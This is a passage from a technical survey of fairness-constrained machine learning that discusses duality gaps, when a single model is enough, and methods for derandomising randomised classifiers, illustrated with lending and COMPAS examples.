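If losses lie between 0 and 1 and some model meets every limit with a margin of $\xi$ left after subtracting $M\nu$, then $\Delta$ is at most $1/\xi$. If $\xi = 0.05$, then $\Delta \le 20$, so the other errors could be multiplied by as much as 21 in the bound.

Making the family richer lowers $\nu$ but usually raises $\bar\zeta$. For a VC dimension of 10 and a failure probability of 1%, the paper's formula gives a $\bar\zeta$ of about 0.10 with 10,000 examples and 0.012 with a million. Large networks often have a VC dimension above the number of training examples, in which case the formula exceeds 1 and provides no guarantee. A different measure of flexibility may give a smaller value, but the theorem is still more useful for showing what makes the duality gap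 grow or shrink than for certifying a particular network.

### The right value and the wrong model

The bound is on the lowest feasible loss, and knowing that loss does not give a lender a model that achieves it. For example, with the two scorecards and a multiplier of 1, model A's total equals the error of the best mixture, but A violates the constraint.

Chamon and colleagues prove that at least one model with the lowest total nearly satisfies the constraints, but they note that several models may tie and training may return a different one. Their result on the training algorithm bounds the error in the estimated value but does not establish whether the last model is feasible. To get a guarantee for both loss and constraints, they return to a mixture that draws uniformly from the models of all $T$ rounds. Its expected violation is at most the sampling error plus a term that shrinks like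 $1/T$.

A plot of the lowest total against the multiplier shows why. For A and B, the line rises with a slope of 0.05 until the multiplier reaches 1, then falls with a slope of −0.05. Those slopes are the gaps of A and B. In general, the slope at any multiplier is the constraint violation of the model that training would choose there. If the peak is smooth, its slope is zero, and the chosen model meets the limit exactly. If the peak is a kink, as here, two or more models tie, and we learn only that some weighted average of their violations is zero.

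A single model may still do well in practice. Chamon and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to classify small photographs while capping its loss on images whose pixels an attacker had altered slightly. Ordinary training gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images but less than 15% after changes of 1% of the pixel range. The constrained network was considerably more robust. It was also more accurate on clean images than a network trained only on altered ones, but took two to five times as many passes through the data to train.

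In one of these runs, the multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. By then the constraint barely conflicted with the objective, much as in Cotter and colleagues' digit experiment.

### How far one model can be from feasible

*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) proves a guarantee for single models by assuming that the losses are convex in the score. For example, if two models put a borrower's chance of repayment at 0.2 and 0.8, and the borrower would repay, an even mixture of the models has an expected squared loss of $(0.64+0.04)/2 = 0.34$, while one model that outputs the average, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25. When the losses are convex, averaging scores is never worse than mixing models, so mixing has no advantage if the model family contains all such averages.

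The proof also requires the objective to be strongly convex. In the problem over all functions, two different functions then can't tie for the lowest total, because their average would have a lower one, so the kink disappears. The losses must also be smooth, some function must satisfy the constraints with room to spare, and the constraints must not be redundant at the optimum.

Let $\phi^\star$ be the best feasible function and $f$ any model in the family with the lowest total at the best multipliers $\lambda$. With $m$ constraints $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_m$, the theorem states that

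$$\max_i\,\lvert \ell_i(f)-\ell_i(\phi^\star)\rvert \;\le\; M\,\bigl[1+\kappa(1+\Delta)\bigr]\sqrt{\frac{2mM\nu\,(1+\lVert\lambda\rVert_1)}{\mu_0}}.$$

The constant $\mu_0$ measures how strongly convex the objective is, $\lVert\lambda\rVert_1$ is the sum of the multipliers, and $\kappa$ is large for badly conditioned problems. Since $\phi^\star$ is feasible, the bound also limits how far $f$ can exceed any constraint. It holds for every model that ties for the lowest total, so it doesn't matter which one training finds.

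The bound on the violation shrinks with the square root of $\nu$, whereas the bound on the value shrinks in proportion to $\nu$. If the multipliers stay about the same, a developer who wants to cut the guaranteed violation to a tenth needs a family a hundred times closer to the full set of functions. In practice, the guarantee for the best round (the one whose multipliers give the highest lower bound) also includes terms for the step size and for how far each training run's total is above the lowest possible.

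Elenter and colleagues tested this on the COMPAS data. They required that a prediction about reoffending hardly change, on average, when they altered only the defendant's recorded gender or race. The model was a small network with 64 hidden units. After accuracy had settled, the model violated at least one constraint in 85% of the rounds, and each constraint but one was violated in 30% to 45% of them. A developer who stopped training at an arbitrary point would probably end up with a model that violated a constraint.

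But the violations were small. The last model and a random draw from the saved models had similar accuracy and sensitivity to gender and race. Elenter and colleagues also varied the richness of the model family by compressing the inputs to fewer dimensions before training. As the theory predicts, the violation fell as the family grew richer, by up to a factor of ten. This is good evidence, from one dataset, that a single model can be enough when the constraint is smooth and convex. It does not carry over to constraints on rates, where averaging scores can fail in the same way as Rigollet and Tong's weighted votes.

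### A penalty that can select one model

The ordinary Lagrangian charges for a violation at a constant price. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, use a price that rises with the size of the violation, an idea from the 1970s called the augmented Lagrangian. For a violation $v$, it adds

$$\lambda v+\alpha v^2$$

to the loss, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the extra charge. Once $v$ falls below $-\lambda/(2\alpha)$, the added amount stays constant, so a model gains nothing by overshooting further.

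The effect is easy to check on models A, B and C, whose gaps are 0.05, −0.05 and 0. With $\lambda = 0$, only A pays:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | A |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 | A |
| 36 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | C |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.18 | C |

Any $\alpha$ above 32 selects model C, which no ordinary multiplier does.

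The duality gap is now zero, but the lender doesn't get the lower error that a mixture would give. Allowing mixtures closed the gap by reducing the achievable error to 0.15. The augmented Lagrangian closes it by raising the lower bound to 0.18, the error of the best single model, or to 0.20 if the lender has only A and B. Boero and colleagues need no assumption about atoms or the richness of the family because they compare their result with the best model in the family, however poor that model is.

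In a family that varies continuously, the squared penalty for a tiny violation is almost zero, so training still has to adjust $\lambda$. Boero and colleagues prove that the models from successive rounds become feasible in the limit, and optimal if the multipliers stay bounded, so there is no need to average over rounds. They also show that enough data can bring the loss arbitrarily close to the lowest feasible loss, whereas the earlier bounds left an error of order $M\nu$ that more data could not remove.

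The assumptions are strong. Each round must find a model whose total is close to the lowest in the whole family, and the gap must shrink to zero over the rounds. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to achieve this for a neural network. The losses must also be twice differentiable in the parameters, and at the optimum the Lagrangian must curve upwards in every direction that the constraints leave open. Networks with more parameters than they need would often violate this curvature condition, because they often have flat directions, in which the parameters change but the predictions don't.

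The experiment used the same COMPAS task. Switching the recorded gender changed 7.6% of predictions for the last model from ordinary Lagrangian training and 1.5% for the last model from the augmented version. The augmented version's last model was also slightly more accurate, and the multipliers swung less during augmented training. A random draw from the ordinary method's saved models did about as well as the augmented method's single model, so the augmented method's advantage over randomising was that the developer had to store only one network.

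### Exact equality

All the results so far assume that some function or model satisfies the constraints with room to spare, or make a similar assumption. Exact demographic parity leaves no room, because it requires the gap between groups' positive prediction rates to be zero. A developer can instead allow a gap of at most $\varepsilon$, but the choice of $\varepsilon$ affects the solution, and a very small value can make training unstable.

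Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, handle equalities directly, with multipliers that may be negative. Instead of spare room, they assume that the family can hit every target slightly above or below the required one. They also assume atomless data, and losses that change gradually with the score. Their bound on the value resembles the earlier one, with an additional term

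$$L\,L_\theta\,R(\nu).$$

The constant $L$ limits how quickly the losses change with the score, and $L_\theta$ limits how quickly the score changes with the parameters. $R(\nu)$ is the greatest distance from a parameter setting that nearly meets the targets to the closest one that meets them exactly. With inequality constraints, the developer can tighten the limits slightly, so that a network close to a function that meets the tightened limits still meets the original ones. An equality constraint can't be tightened in this way, so correcting a small approximation error may require a large change in the parameters.

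This theorem is also about the value. The accompanying result on training bounds the average of the Lagrangian over the rounds, and Barthakur and Chamon note that it doesn't show that any one model is feasible. On COMPAS, over ten random splits, exact parity gave the smallest difference in rates between groups, about the same as a tolerance of 0.0001. A tolerance of 0.01 left noticeably larger differences. Barthakur and Chamon also prescribed the share of positive predictions for every group. A target of 50% gave the same test accuracy as ordinary demographic parity, while targets of 10% and 90% produced nearly constant classifiers.

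### Measuring what averaging hides

Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, address the kink without assuming convex losses. They use kernel methods, which build a function by comparing an input with stored examples. Their kernel functions can approximate any function in a much larger, decomposable set, which is enough to close the duality gap when the data are atomless. Training starts with a restricted set of these functions and allows more complex ones as the amount of data grows, slowly enough to control sampling error. This removes the fixed error from $\nu$.

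An error called the closure-realization gap can remain. It measures how far the averaged constraint values that the Lagrangian certifies are from the values that optimal single functions achieve. If the peak in the plot of the lowest total is smooth, the gap is zero and one deterministic model is enough. If the peak is a kink, the gap may be positive, and the guarantee then allows a violation of that size however much data the developer collects. The gap depends on the population and the kernel family, so a better training algorithm would not reduce it.

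Rahimi and colleagues connect this with the mixtures of Agarwal and colleagues. In the larger set, the lender can achieve any certified average without a lottery by splicing functions together, as with the income digits. The kernel family is not decomposable, so the spliced function may lie outside it.

The amount of data the result requires depends on the population, and the paper proves that no single sample size works for every population, even without constraints. The feasibility guarantee relies on an assumption about how the trained models behave as the sample grows. The theorem covers kernel methods, so extending it to large neural networks would take further proof.

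### When a smooth loss replaces a rate

The lender's constraints are mostly about rates, for which the guarantees are weaker. Chamon and colleagues' proof that there is no duality gap over all functions covers rates, because it doesn't require smooth losses. Their guarantee that a random draw from all the rounds is nearly feasible also covers rates. Their bound for a real model family does not, because no finite $M$ describes the jump at the threshold.

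Elenter and colleagues' guarantee for single models requires convex losses, and Boero and colleagues' requires twice-differentiable ones. Barthakur and Chamon's assumptions also fail for rates on a finite sample, because selection rates come from whole numbers of people and the model family therefore can't hit every nearby target. Rahimi and colleagues motivate their work with error rates and recall, but their sampling bounds use a technique that normally requires losses to change gradually.

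In experiments, developers get round the problem with a smooth stand-in, like the proxy constraints described earlier. A common choice is the sigmoid

$$\sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-8(s-0.5)}},$$

which rises from near 0 to near 1 as the score $s$ passes 0.5. But parity under the sigmoid can hide a large difference in decisions. Suppose everyone in group $a$ scores 0.55, while in group $b$ 60% score 0.9 and 40% score 0.1. The sigmoid gives selection rates of 59.9% and 59.2%, so the groups look almost equal. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender actually accepts 100% of group $a$ and 60% of group $b$.

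Chamon and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that every training score lies at least $\tau$ from the threshold. Under that assumption, minimising the smooth Lagrangian comes within

$$2\,\lVert\lambda\rVert_1\,\bigl(1-\sigma(0.5+\tau)\bigr)$$

of minimising the true one. For multipliers that add up to 1, a margin of 0.1 gives 0.62, which is almost useless for a loss between 0 and 1. Even the largest possible margin, 0.5, gives 0.036. A steeper sigmoid improves these figures, but it also raises $M$, and with it the bound's allowance for the limits of the family. A sigmoid isn't convex either, so Elenter and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it.

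Smooth training can still come close to the required rates. In another COMPAS experiment, Chamon and colleagues used this sigmoid to train a logistic model under the constraint that its rate of predicted reoffending for any racial group be at most one percentage point above the overall rate. Without the constraint, the model predicted reoffending for 52.2% of Black defendants and 24.1% of white defendants. With it, the rate for white defendants was 39.8%, and the rate for Black defendants was about 1.5 points above the overall rate on test data, slightly over the limit. There was almost no loss of accuracy. The theory doesn't explain why one model did so well here, because the theorems assume a much richer family of models than logistic ones.

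## Turning a randomised classifier into a fixed one

Instead of using one model from a good mixture, a developer can derandomise the mixture by replacing it with a fixed rule that has nearly the same rates. The rule may combine several models, so it can lie outside the family that training searched. When the data have no atoms, meaning that no single input has positive probability, the theorem of Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz guarantees that a fixed rule with the same rates exists, but it does not supply one. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) studies simple ways to build a rule that comes close.

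Cotter and colleagues have the developer list $m$ rates that the fixed rule should preserve, each an average of some yes-or-no outcome over a stated set of people. The list usually contains the rates that training minimised and constrained. The fixed rule does not have to resemble the randomised classifier on each applicant, because for someone with an acceptance probability of 1/2, "yes" and "no" are equally far from it. Searching directly for a fixed rule with the listed rates would be another constrained training problem, and the only suitable methods that Cotter and colleagues knew of return randomised classifiers. Their conversions therefore start from a finished randomised classifier and do not depend on how it was trained.

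### The limit that atoms impose

Suppose 20% of a group have identical data, and the randomised classifier accepts each of them with probability 0.3. On average, they add 6 percentage points to the group's acceptance rate. A fixed classifier must accept all of them or none, so they add either 20 points or 0, which differs from the randomised classifier's average by at least 6 points.

Cotter and colleagues prove a general version. Let $r(f)$ be a rate under the randomised classifier $f$, and $r(\hat f)$ the same rate under a fixed rule $\hat f$. For any $f$, there is some yes-or-no loss and some assignment of labels for which every fixed rule has

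$$\lvert r(f)-r(\hat f)\rvert \;\ge\; \max_x\; P[X=x]\,\min\{f(x),\,1-f(x)\}.$$

Here the probability is taken among the people whom the rate covers. In the example, the right-hand side is $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$.

The bound does not apply to every rate. A lender who rejects everyone at the atom could restore the group's selection rate by accepting another 6% of the group elsewhere. But suppose everyone at the atom would repay and no one else in the group would. The share of the group who would repay and get a loan is then 6% under the randomised classifier, and either 0% or 20% under any fixed rule, whatever the lender does with everyone else.

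An atom does little harm if it is light or if the classifier is nearly certain on it. If the classifier accepted the same 20% with probability 0.01, the bound would fall to 0.2 percentage points. A good conversion should therefore improve both as atoms get lighter and as the classifier gets less random.

### Thresholding at one half

The standard conversion accepts an applicant when $f(x) > 1/2$. For a mixture of classifiers, this is a weighted majority vote. This rule would be the most accurate if $f(x)$ were the probability that the applicant repays, but $f(x)$ is the probability that the randomised classifier accepts them. If $f(x) = 0.51$ for everyone, the randomised classifier rejects 49% of applicants and the thresholded rule rejects nobody.

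For any rate, the change due to thresholding is at most

$$E\bigl[\min\{f(X),\,1-f(X)\}\bigr],$$

averaged over the people the rate covers. This is small if the classifier is nearly deterministic. Unlike the lower bound, it does not shrink as atoms get lighter, and in the example with 0.51 it equals the actual change of 0.49.

Thresholding also reduces the earlier mixture of models 1 and 2, which had weights of 1/3 and 2/3, to model 2 alone. The model with more weight always determines the outcome, as in Rigollet and Tong's example of weighted votes. The selection rates go from 50% in both groups to 45% and 55%, and the error rises from 22% to 24%.

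### Hashing

A hash function turns data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. Cotter and colleagues use such a number in place of the coin. A randomised classifier in effect draws a fresh number between 0 and 1 for every decision and accepts if $f(x)$ is at least as large. The hashed rule calculates the number from the applicant's data. If the hash function $h$ returns a whole number from 1 to $k$, the rule is to accept when

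$$f(x) \;\ge\; \frac{2h(x)-1}{2k}.$$

In a toy version, the lender's software encodes each applicant's data as a whole number $c$ from 0 to 100. The developer draws two more numbers from the same range, say 37 and 12, and keeps them permanently. The hash is one plus the remainder when $37c + 12$ is divided by 101, so $k = 101$.

Suppose an applicant has code 58 and an acceptance probability of 2/3. The calculation gives $37 \times 58 + 12 = 2158$, which leaves a remainder of 37 and so a hash of 38. The threshold is $75/202$, or about 0.37, which is below 2/3, so the lender accepts. A second applicant has the same acceptance probability but code 59. The remainder is 74 and the threshold is about 0.74, which is above 2/3, so the lender rejects. Each applicant would get the same answer if they applied again with the same data.

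With the two constants drawn at random, the hashes of any two different codes are independent of each other. Cotter and colleagues need only this pairwise independence, because it makes the variances of the individual decisions add up. Suppose a group has $N$ equally common inputs. The variance of its selection rate under the hashed rule is then at most $1/(4N)$, apart from a small effect of using only $k$ possible thresholds. Let $P_i(x)$ be the share of the people covered by rate $i$ who have input $x$. Leaving out terms that vanish as $k$ grows, the theorem bounds the change in all $m$ rates at once by

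$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{\delta}\sum_x P_i(x)^2\, f(x)\,(1-f(x))}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of hash function.

For four rates, a 5% chance of failure and acceptance probabilities of 1/2, the bound is ten percentage points if each rate covers 2,000 equally common inputs, and one point if each covers 200,000. These bounds are loose, since the standard deviation of a rate with 2,000 inputs is only about 1.1 points. A developer can also check the rule on fresh data before using it.

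Hashing doesn't solve the problem of heavy atoms. If an atom contains 20% of a group and has an acceptance probability of 0.3, hashing accepts everyone in it with probability 0.3 and otherwise rejects them all. The group's selection rate is then either 14 percentage points higher or six points lower than under the randomised classifier.

### Variable binning

For a mixture, Cotter and colleagues propose another conversion, which gives each applicant to one of the models:

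1. Divide the applicants into clusters.
2. Give each applicant a position between 0 and 1 within the cluster.
3. Add a random shift, drawn once for each cluster, and drop the whole-number part of the result.
4. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into slices as long as the mixture's weights, and use the model whose slice contains the applicant.

With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, model 1 gets the slice from 0 to 1/3. An applicant at position 0.85 in a cluster with a shift of 0.30 lands at 1.15, which wraps around to 0.15, so model 1 decides. The earlier method of choosing between two scorecards by the last two digits of income works the same way, without the shift. Incomes that agree in all their other digits form a cluster, and the last two digits give the position.

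The bound resembles the one for hashing, with clusters in place of single inputs and no terms in $k$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{\delta}\sum_c P_i(c)^2\, E_i\bigl[f(X)(1-f(X)) \mid c\bigr]}.$$

Because the slices match the weights, the method can work with fewer pieces than hashing, which relies on many pieces of about the same size. With few clusters, though, the guarantee is weak. For a single rate, 25 equally large clusters, acceptance probabilities of 1/2 and a 5% chance of failure, it allows the rate to change by up to 45 percentage points.

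### How the conversions did in tests

In 2019, Cotter and colleagues tried these methods on six datasets. Five were public: COMPAS, crime rates in US communities, bar exam results, census incomes, and the toxicity of Wikipedia comments. The sixth was a company's private data on whether two descriptions referred to the same business. All the models were linear, and training used the proxy constraints described earlier.

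One task was to match ROC curves. Training maximised the sum of the true positive rates at false positive rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. At each of these points, the protected group's true positive rate had to be within one percentage point of the overall rate. This produced 24 constraints on true and false positive rates, so the best mixture could have needed 25 models, but the mixtures contained only three to five. The table gives the change in the objective on test data when each conversion replaced the mixture:

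| Dataset | Models in mixture | Thresholding | Hashing | Variable binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community crime | 4 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | 5 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Law School (bar exam) | 5 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Census incomes | 3 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Wikipedia comments | 4 | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Business matching | 3 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

On the Law School data, thresholding missed the objective by 0.099, an average of about 2.5 percentage points for each of the four rates the objective sums. It did more damage to fairness there, and at one of the four points the gap between the protected group and the population changed by 11 percentage points. On COMPAS, however, thresholding did slightly better than hashing.

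Hashing and variable binning matched the mixtures closely but not exactly. On training data, neither changed any gap by more than about one percentage point. On test data, hashing changed a gap by up to three points and variable binning by up to two, both above the one-point tolerance. A lender with a strict limit would need a margin for the conversion as well as for sampling error.

In the other task, regression, Cotter and colleagues divided the range of a model's outputs into ten equal bins and required the protected group's share in each bin to be within one percentage point of the population's share. This gave 20 constraints, and the mixtures had four to eight models. Averaging the models' outputs took the place of thresholding. On the Law School test data, averaging changed the squared error by 0.262 and hashing changed it by 0.002. Cotter and colleagues conclude that averaging failed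 on four of the six datasets.

That verdict is right if the aim is to imitate the mixture. But squared error is convex, so averaging can only lower it, and these changes improved accuracy. On fairness, averaging stayed about as close to the mixture as hashing did on five of the six test sets. On the Wikipedia data, though, averaging changed one bin's gap by nine percentage points, compared with one point for hashing. Variable binning did worse on those data, with a change of 18 points. The experiments used a version with 25 clusters and no random shifts, which its theorem doesn't cover.

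### Keeping the best single model instead

The training program also returned the best single model it had found, as judged by a heuristic. In the ROC task, this model violated the constraints much more than the mixture did. On the Law School data, the hashed rule followed the mixture's ROC curves much more closely than the best single model did. These results are consistent with the experiments in which one trained network came close to meeting its constraints, because those networks were more flexible than linear models and had fewer requirements to meet.

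Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, find that the number of requirements can determine whether a single fixed predictor is enough. Their algorithm trains a predictor of probabilities over many rounds, and they test whether its predictions match actual frequencies. Each test averages the prediction errors, with weights that depend on the predictions. If there is only one test and its weights vary smoothly, the predictor from some round passes it. The average violation over a long run is close to zero, so the violation cannot stay well above zero or well below it. The predictor also changes only slightly from round to round, so the violation cannot move from one side to the other without coming close to zero. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a step size of 0.025, for example, any 401 consecutive rounds include a predictor that passes the test they analyse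 in most detail.

This argument doesn't hold when there are two tests. Casacuberta and colleagues construct a case in which the predictor moves round a circle, and in every round it fails at least one test by a margin that never shrinks. Their algorithm must then draw a round at random. In the earlier example with models A and B, a single constraint caused the same problem, because training jumped between two models instead of changing one gradually.

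### Orderliness

The applicants with codes 58 and 59 show the main drawback of hashing. They have the same acceptance probability and may differ by a dollar of income, yet one gets a loan and the other does not. Cotter and colleagues loosely use "orderliness" to mean how consistently a classifier treats similar cases. A randomised classifier is the least orderly, since it may give the same person different answers. Hashing fixes each person's answer but can still give near-identical people different answers. Thresholding is the most orderly of the three.

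Hashing preserves group rates because of this disorder, which lets many small, unrelated decisions average out. The developer can compromise by grouping similar inputs into clusters and hashing the cluster instead of the person, so that everyone in a cluster faces the same threshold. With fewer, larger clusters, the decisions average out less reliably. Suppose all acceptance probabilities are 1/2 and the clusters are equally large. With 10,000 clusters, the selection rate is typically about half a percentage point from its target. With 100 clusters, it is typically five points off, which is too much for a lender whose maximum allowed gap is one point.

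Cotter and colleagues measured this trade-off by projecting the inputs onto a random line, cutting the line into equal bins and hashing the bins. On average over 50 random draws, the fixed classifier matched the mixture more closely as the number of bins grew. With few bins, variable binning was generally more accurate than hashing.

Somebody also has to decide which applicants count as similar. Two applicants on either side of a cluster's edge can face very different thresholds, so the lender should be able to justify treating them as different. For example, if the clusters are income bands with a boundary at \$40,000, applicants who earn \$39,990 and \$40,010 fall into different clusters.

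Disorder reliably keeps the rates, but a mostly orderly rule can also keep them. The earlier rule that accepted credit scores between 680 and 800 matched both target rates and was orderly except at its two cutoffs.

### Giving similar people similar chances

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, look for a conversion that preserves both the rates and the similar treatment of similar people. They assume a distance $d(x,x')$ between 0 and 1 that expresses how different two applicants are. A randomised classifier is metric-fair if

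$$\lvert f(x)-f(x')\rvert \;\le\; \alpha\,d(x,x')+\beta$$

for every pair, where smaller values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ make the requirement stricter. For a fixed rule that the developer draws at random, the left-hand side becomes the probability that the two applicants get different decisions.

By this standard, hashing every input separately is almost as bad as possible. A classifier that accepts everyone with probability very close to 1/2 treats all applicants nearly alike. After hashing, each pair of applicants has independent thresholds, so their decisions differ about half the time, as they would if we tossed a separate coin for each person and kept the result. Wu and colleagues prove that such examples exist for any distance measure and any number of people.

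At the other extreme, the developer can draw a single threshold at random between 0 and 1 and apply it to everyone. Two applicants then get different decisions only if the threshold falls between their acceptance probabilities, which happens with probability $\lvert f(x)-f(x')\rvert$. This preserves metric fairness perfectly, but the resulting rates can be far from those of the randomised classifier. If everyone's acceptance probability is close to 1/2, the lender will accept nearly everyone or nearly no one.

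The mixture of models 1 and 2 shows the same problem in a milder form. Suppose that model 1 accepts everyone in group $a$ whom model 2 accepts, and that the reverse holds in group $b$. The single threshold then leads to one of three rules:

| Threshold | Selection rate in $a$ | Selection rate in $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | 60% | 55% |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 45% | 55% |
| Above 2/3 | 45% | 40% |

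Each row has the same chance of coming up. The rates average 50% in both groups, but no single row satisfies demographic parity.

Wu and colleagues' compromise uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts inputs into buckets so that two inputs land in different buckets with probability exactly equal to the distance between them, $d(x,x')$. For income, the lender could use bands \$5,000 wide and choose at random where the bands begin. Applicants whose incomes differ by \$500 would then fall into different bands with probability 0.1, so their distance is 0.1. An ordinary hash function then gives each bucket its own threshold.

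The probability of different decisions follows from two cases. Let $f \le f'$ be the two acceptance probabilities, and $d$ the distance. With probability $1-d$, the applicants share a threshold, and it separates them with probability $f'-f$. With probability $d$, they have independent thresholds, and their decisions differ with probability $f(1-f')+f'(1-f)$. Together this gives

$$(f'-f) + 2d\,f(1-f').$$

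The product $f(1-f')$ is at most 1/4, so the conversion raises $\alpha$ by at most 1/2. It also adds a small amount to $\beta$, because the thresholds take only $k$ values.

Take two applicants with incomes \$500 apart and acceptance probabilities of 0.50 and 0.55. The last column of the table assumes that all acceptance probabilities are close to 1/2 and that incomes are spread evenly over a range of \$125,000:

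| Conversion | Chance of different decisions | Typical error in selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each input | 50% | Near zero with many inputs |
| Bands of \$1,000 | 27.5% | 4.5 points |
| Bands of \$5,000 | 9.5% | 10 points |
| One threshold for everyone | 5% | 50 points |

Using more features would give more buckets and smaller errors in the rates, but it would also separate more people.

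These probabilities apply before the developer draws the hash functions. Once the rule is fixed, some near-identical pairs will always get different answers, because any fixed rule that accepts some people and rejects others has to change its answer somewhere. Wu and colleagues therefore also bound the share of such pairs. In their example, the classifier has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and there are 500 possible thresholds. With probability at least 75%, the fixed rule then gives different decisions to at most 24% of pairs within a distance of 0.05.

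A developer can use the method without knowing how the classifier was trained. The method also lets the developer use different features for hashing and for prediction. For example, a lender could leave postcodes out of the hash so that applicants who differ only in their postcode face the same threshold.

However, not every distance measure has a locality-sensitive hash, and someone still has to choose a suitable one. The method also preserves only the fairness that the randomised classifier already has. In a mixture of a few linear models, the acceptance probability jumps at each model's boundary. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, it can jump by 2/3 between near-identical people, so $\beta$ is already large before the classifier is made fixed. The softmax classifiers described earlier suit the method better if their estimated probabilities change smoothly with the data.

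Errors can also arise in group rates. The error in a rate depends on how evenly the people it covers are spread over the buckets, and members of a small group with similar incomes may fall into only a few of them. Wu and colleagues leave guarantees for protected groups to future work.

### Rounding results from 2026

Three papers from 2026 strengthen the guarantees by making the fixed choices more independent of one another. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) considers training data that an adversary has corrupted. If the adversary can replace 10% of the examples, the best guaranteed error for a fixed rule is about 20%. For a randomised rule it is 15%, or 10% if the learner knows how the inputs are distributed. The proof that fixed rules cannot do better relies on a single input that has a large probability.

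Without heavy atoms, the developer can convert the randomised rule by giving each input its own pseudo-random number, much as in hashing. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error then rises by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{p\,\log(1/\delta)},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the largest atom. Blanc uses numbers that are independent in larger sets than pairs, which is why the chance of failure enters through a logarithm. The 2019 bound grows with $\sqrt{1/\delta}$ instead. At $\delta = 0.001$, $\sqrt{1/\delta}$ is about 32, while $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ is about 2.6.

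The difference between pairwise and full independence matters for small groups. In the earlier case of four rates, each covering 2,000 equally common inputs, pairwise independence limited the change to ten percentage points. With fully independent choices, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, reduces this limit to 3.6 points for the same 5% chance of failure. Blanc's result covers only the error measured against one target rule, not group rates.

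Casacuberta and colleagues' version is broader. They divide the population into regions that each hold at most a share $w$ of it, and independently draw one model from the mixture for each region. For any bounded quantity chosen in advance, the average changes by at most a constant times $\sqrt{w\log(e/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. A group's selection rate is an average of this kind divided by the group's share of the population. The method assumes that essentially no single input has probability greater than $w$. The developer can find suitable regions from roughly $1/w$ unlabelled examples, up to logarithmic factors.

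*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea and gives explicit constants. To keep the added error below five percentage points with a failure probability of 2.5%, each region may hold at most 1/738 of the population. The result assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, a standardised log-concave distribution (a family of single-peaked shapes that includes the Gaussian), or a uniform distribution over lists of yes-or-no features. With the uniform distribution, ten features are enough, because they split the population into 1,024 equal regions. Real applicants rarely follow any of these distributions, but the calculation requires only that the regions be small.

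A region that holds a small share of the whole population may still hold a large share of a group. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, a region with 1/738 of all applicants could hold 2.7% of the group. The guarantee for the group's selection rate would then weaken from five percentage points to about 22. A developer who wants to preserve group rates should therefore limit each region's share of every group. Drawing by region is more orderly than hashing each person, because everyone in a region faces the same model, but neighbours on either side of a border may still face different ones.

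For data with heavy atoms, Casacuberta and colleagues suggest estimating the average label at each atom directly and handling those inputs separately. This works for a predictor that may output any number, such as a 60% chance of repayment. A lender who must give a fixed yes or no to everyone at an atom is still subject to the 2019 lower bound.

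## Why a fixed model can be hard to compute

When many applicants share the same data, a good fixed rule may exist but take too much computation to find. The clearest evidence comes from multi-distribution learning, in which a developer has samples from $k$ populations and wants one classifier that does well on all of them. For example, a lender working in ten towns might want the lowest possible error in the town where its classifier does worst. Each population acts as a constraint, as each corrupted dataset did in Cotter and colleagues' digit experiment.

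Let $\mathrm{err}_i(h)$ be the error of model $h$ on population $i$. The benchmark is the worst-population error of the best single model in the family $\mathcal H$:

$$\mathrm{OPT} = \min_{h\in\mathcal H}\,\max_i\,\mathrm{err}_i(h).$$

Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, compare two guarantees. One is for a fixed classifier $f$, which may lie outside the family, and the other is for a mixture $Q$:

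$$\begin{aligned}
\text{fixed:}\quad & \max_i\,\mathrm{err}_i(f) \le \mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon\\
\text{randomised:}\quad & \max_i\,\textstyle\sum_h Q(h)\,\mathrm{err}_i(h) \le \mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

The randomised guarantee first averages each population's error over the models, then takes the worst population. The methods that needed the least data gave only this guarantee, except when some model in the family makes no errors on any population. In that case, efficient methods already returned a fixed classifier.

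### Ten bad models that make a good mixture

Suppose that everyone in town $i$ has the same input $x_i$, and that everyone in all ten towns would repay. The lender has ten models, and model $i$ rejects $x_i$ but accepts everyone else. An even mixture wrongly rejects 10% of applicants in each town. Each model on its own rejects everybody in one town, so its worst error is 100%. Larsen and colleagues give the example with $k$ populations, where the mixture's worst expected error is $1/k$ and every model in it has a worst error of 1.

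A lender who draws one of these models and keeps it therefore loses the guarantee, whichever model comes up. In general, if each of $k$ populations has an expected error of at most $r$, the chance that a given population's error exceeds $2kr$ is below $1/(2k)$. Adding these chances over all $k$ populations shows that, with probability at least 1/2, no error exceeds $2kr$. For ten populations with expected errors of at most 5%, $2kr$ is 100%, a limit that every model meets.

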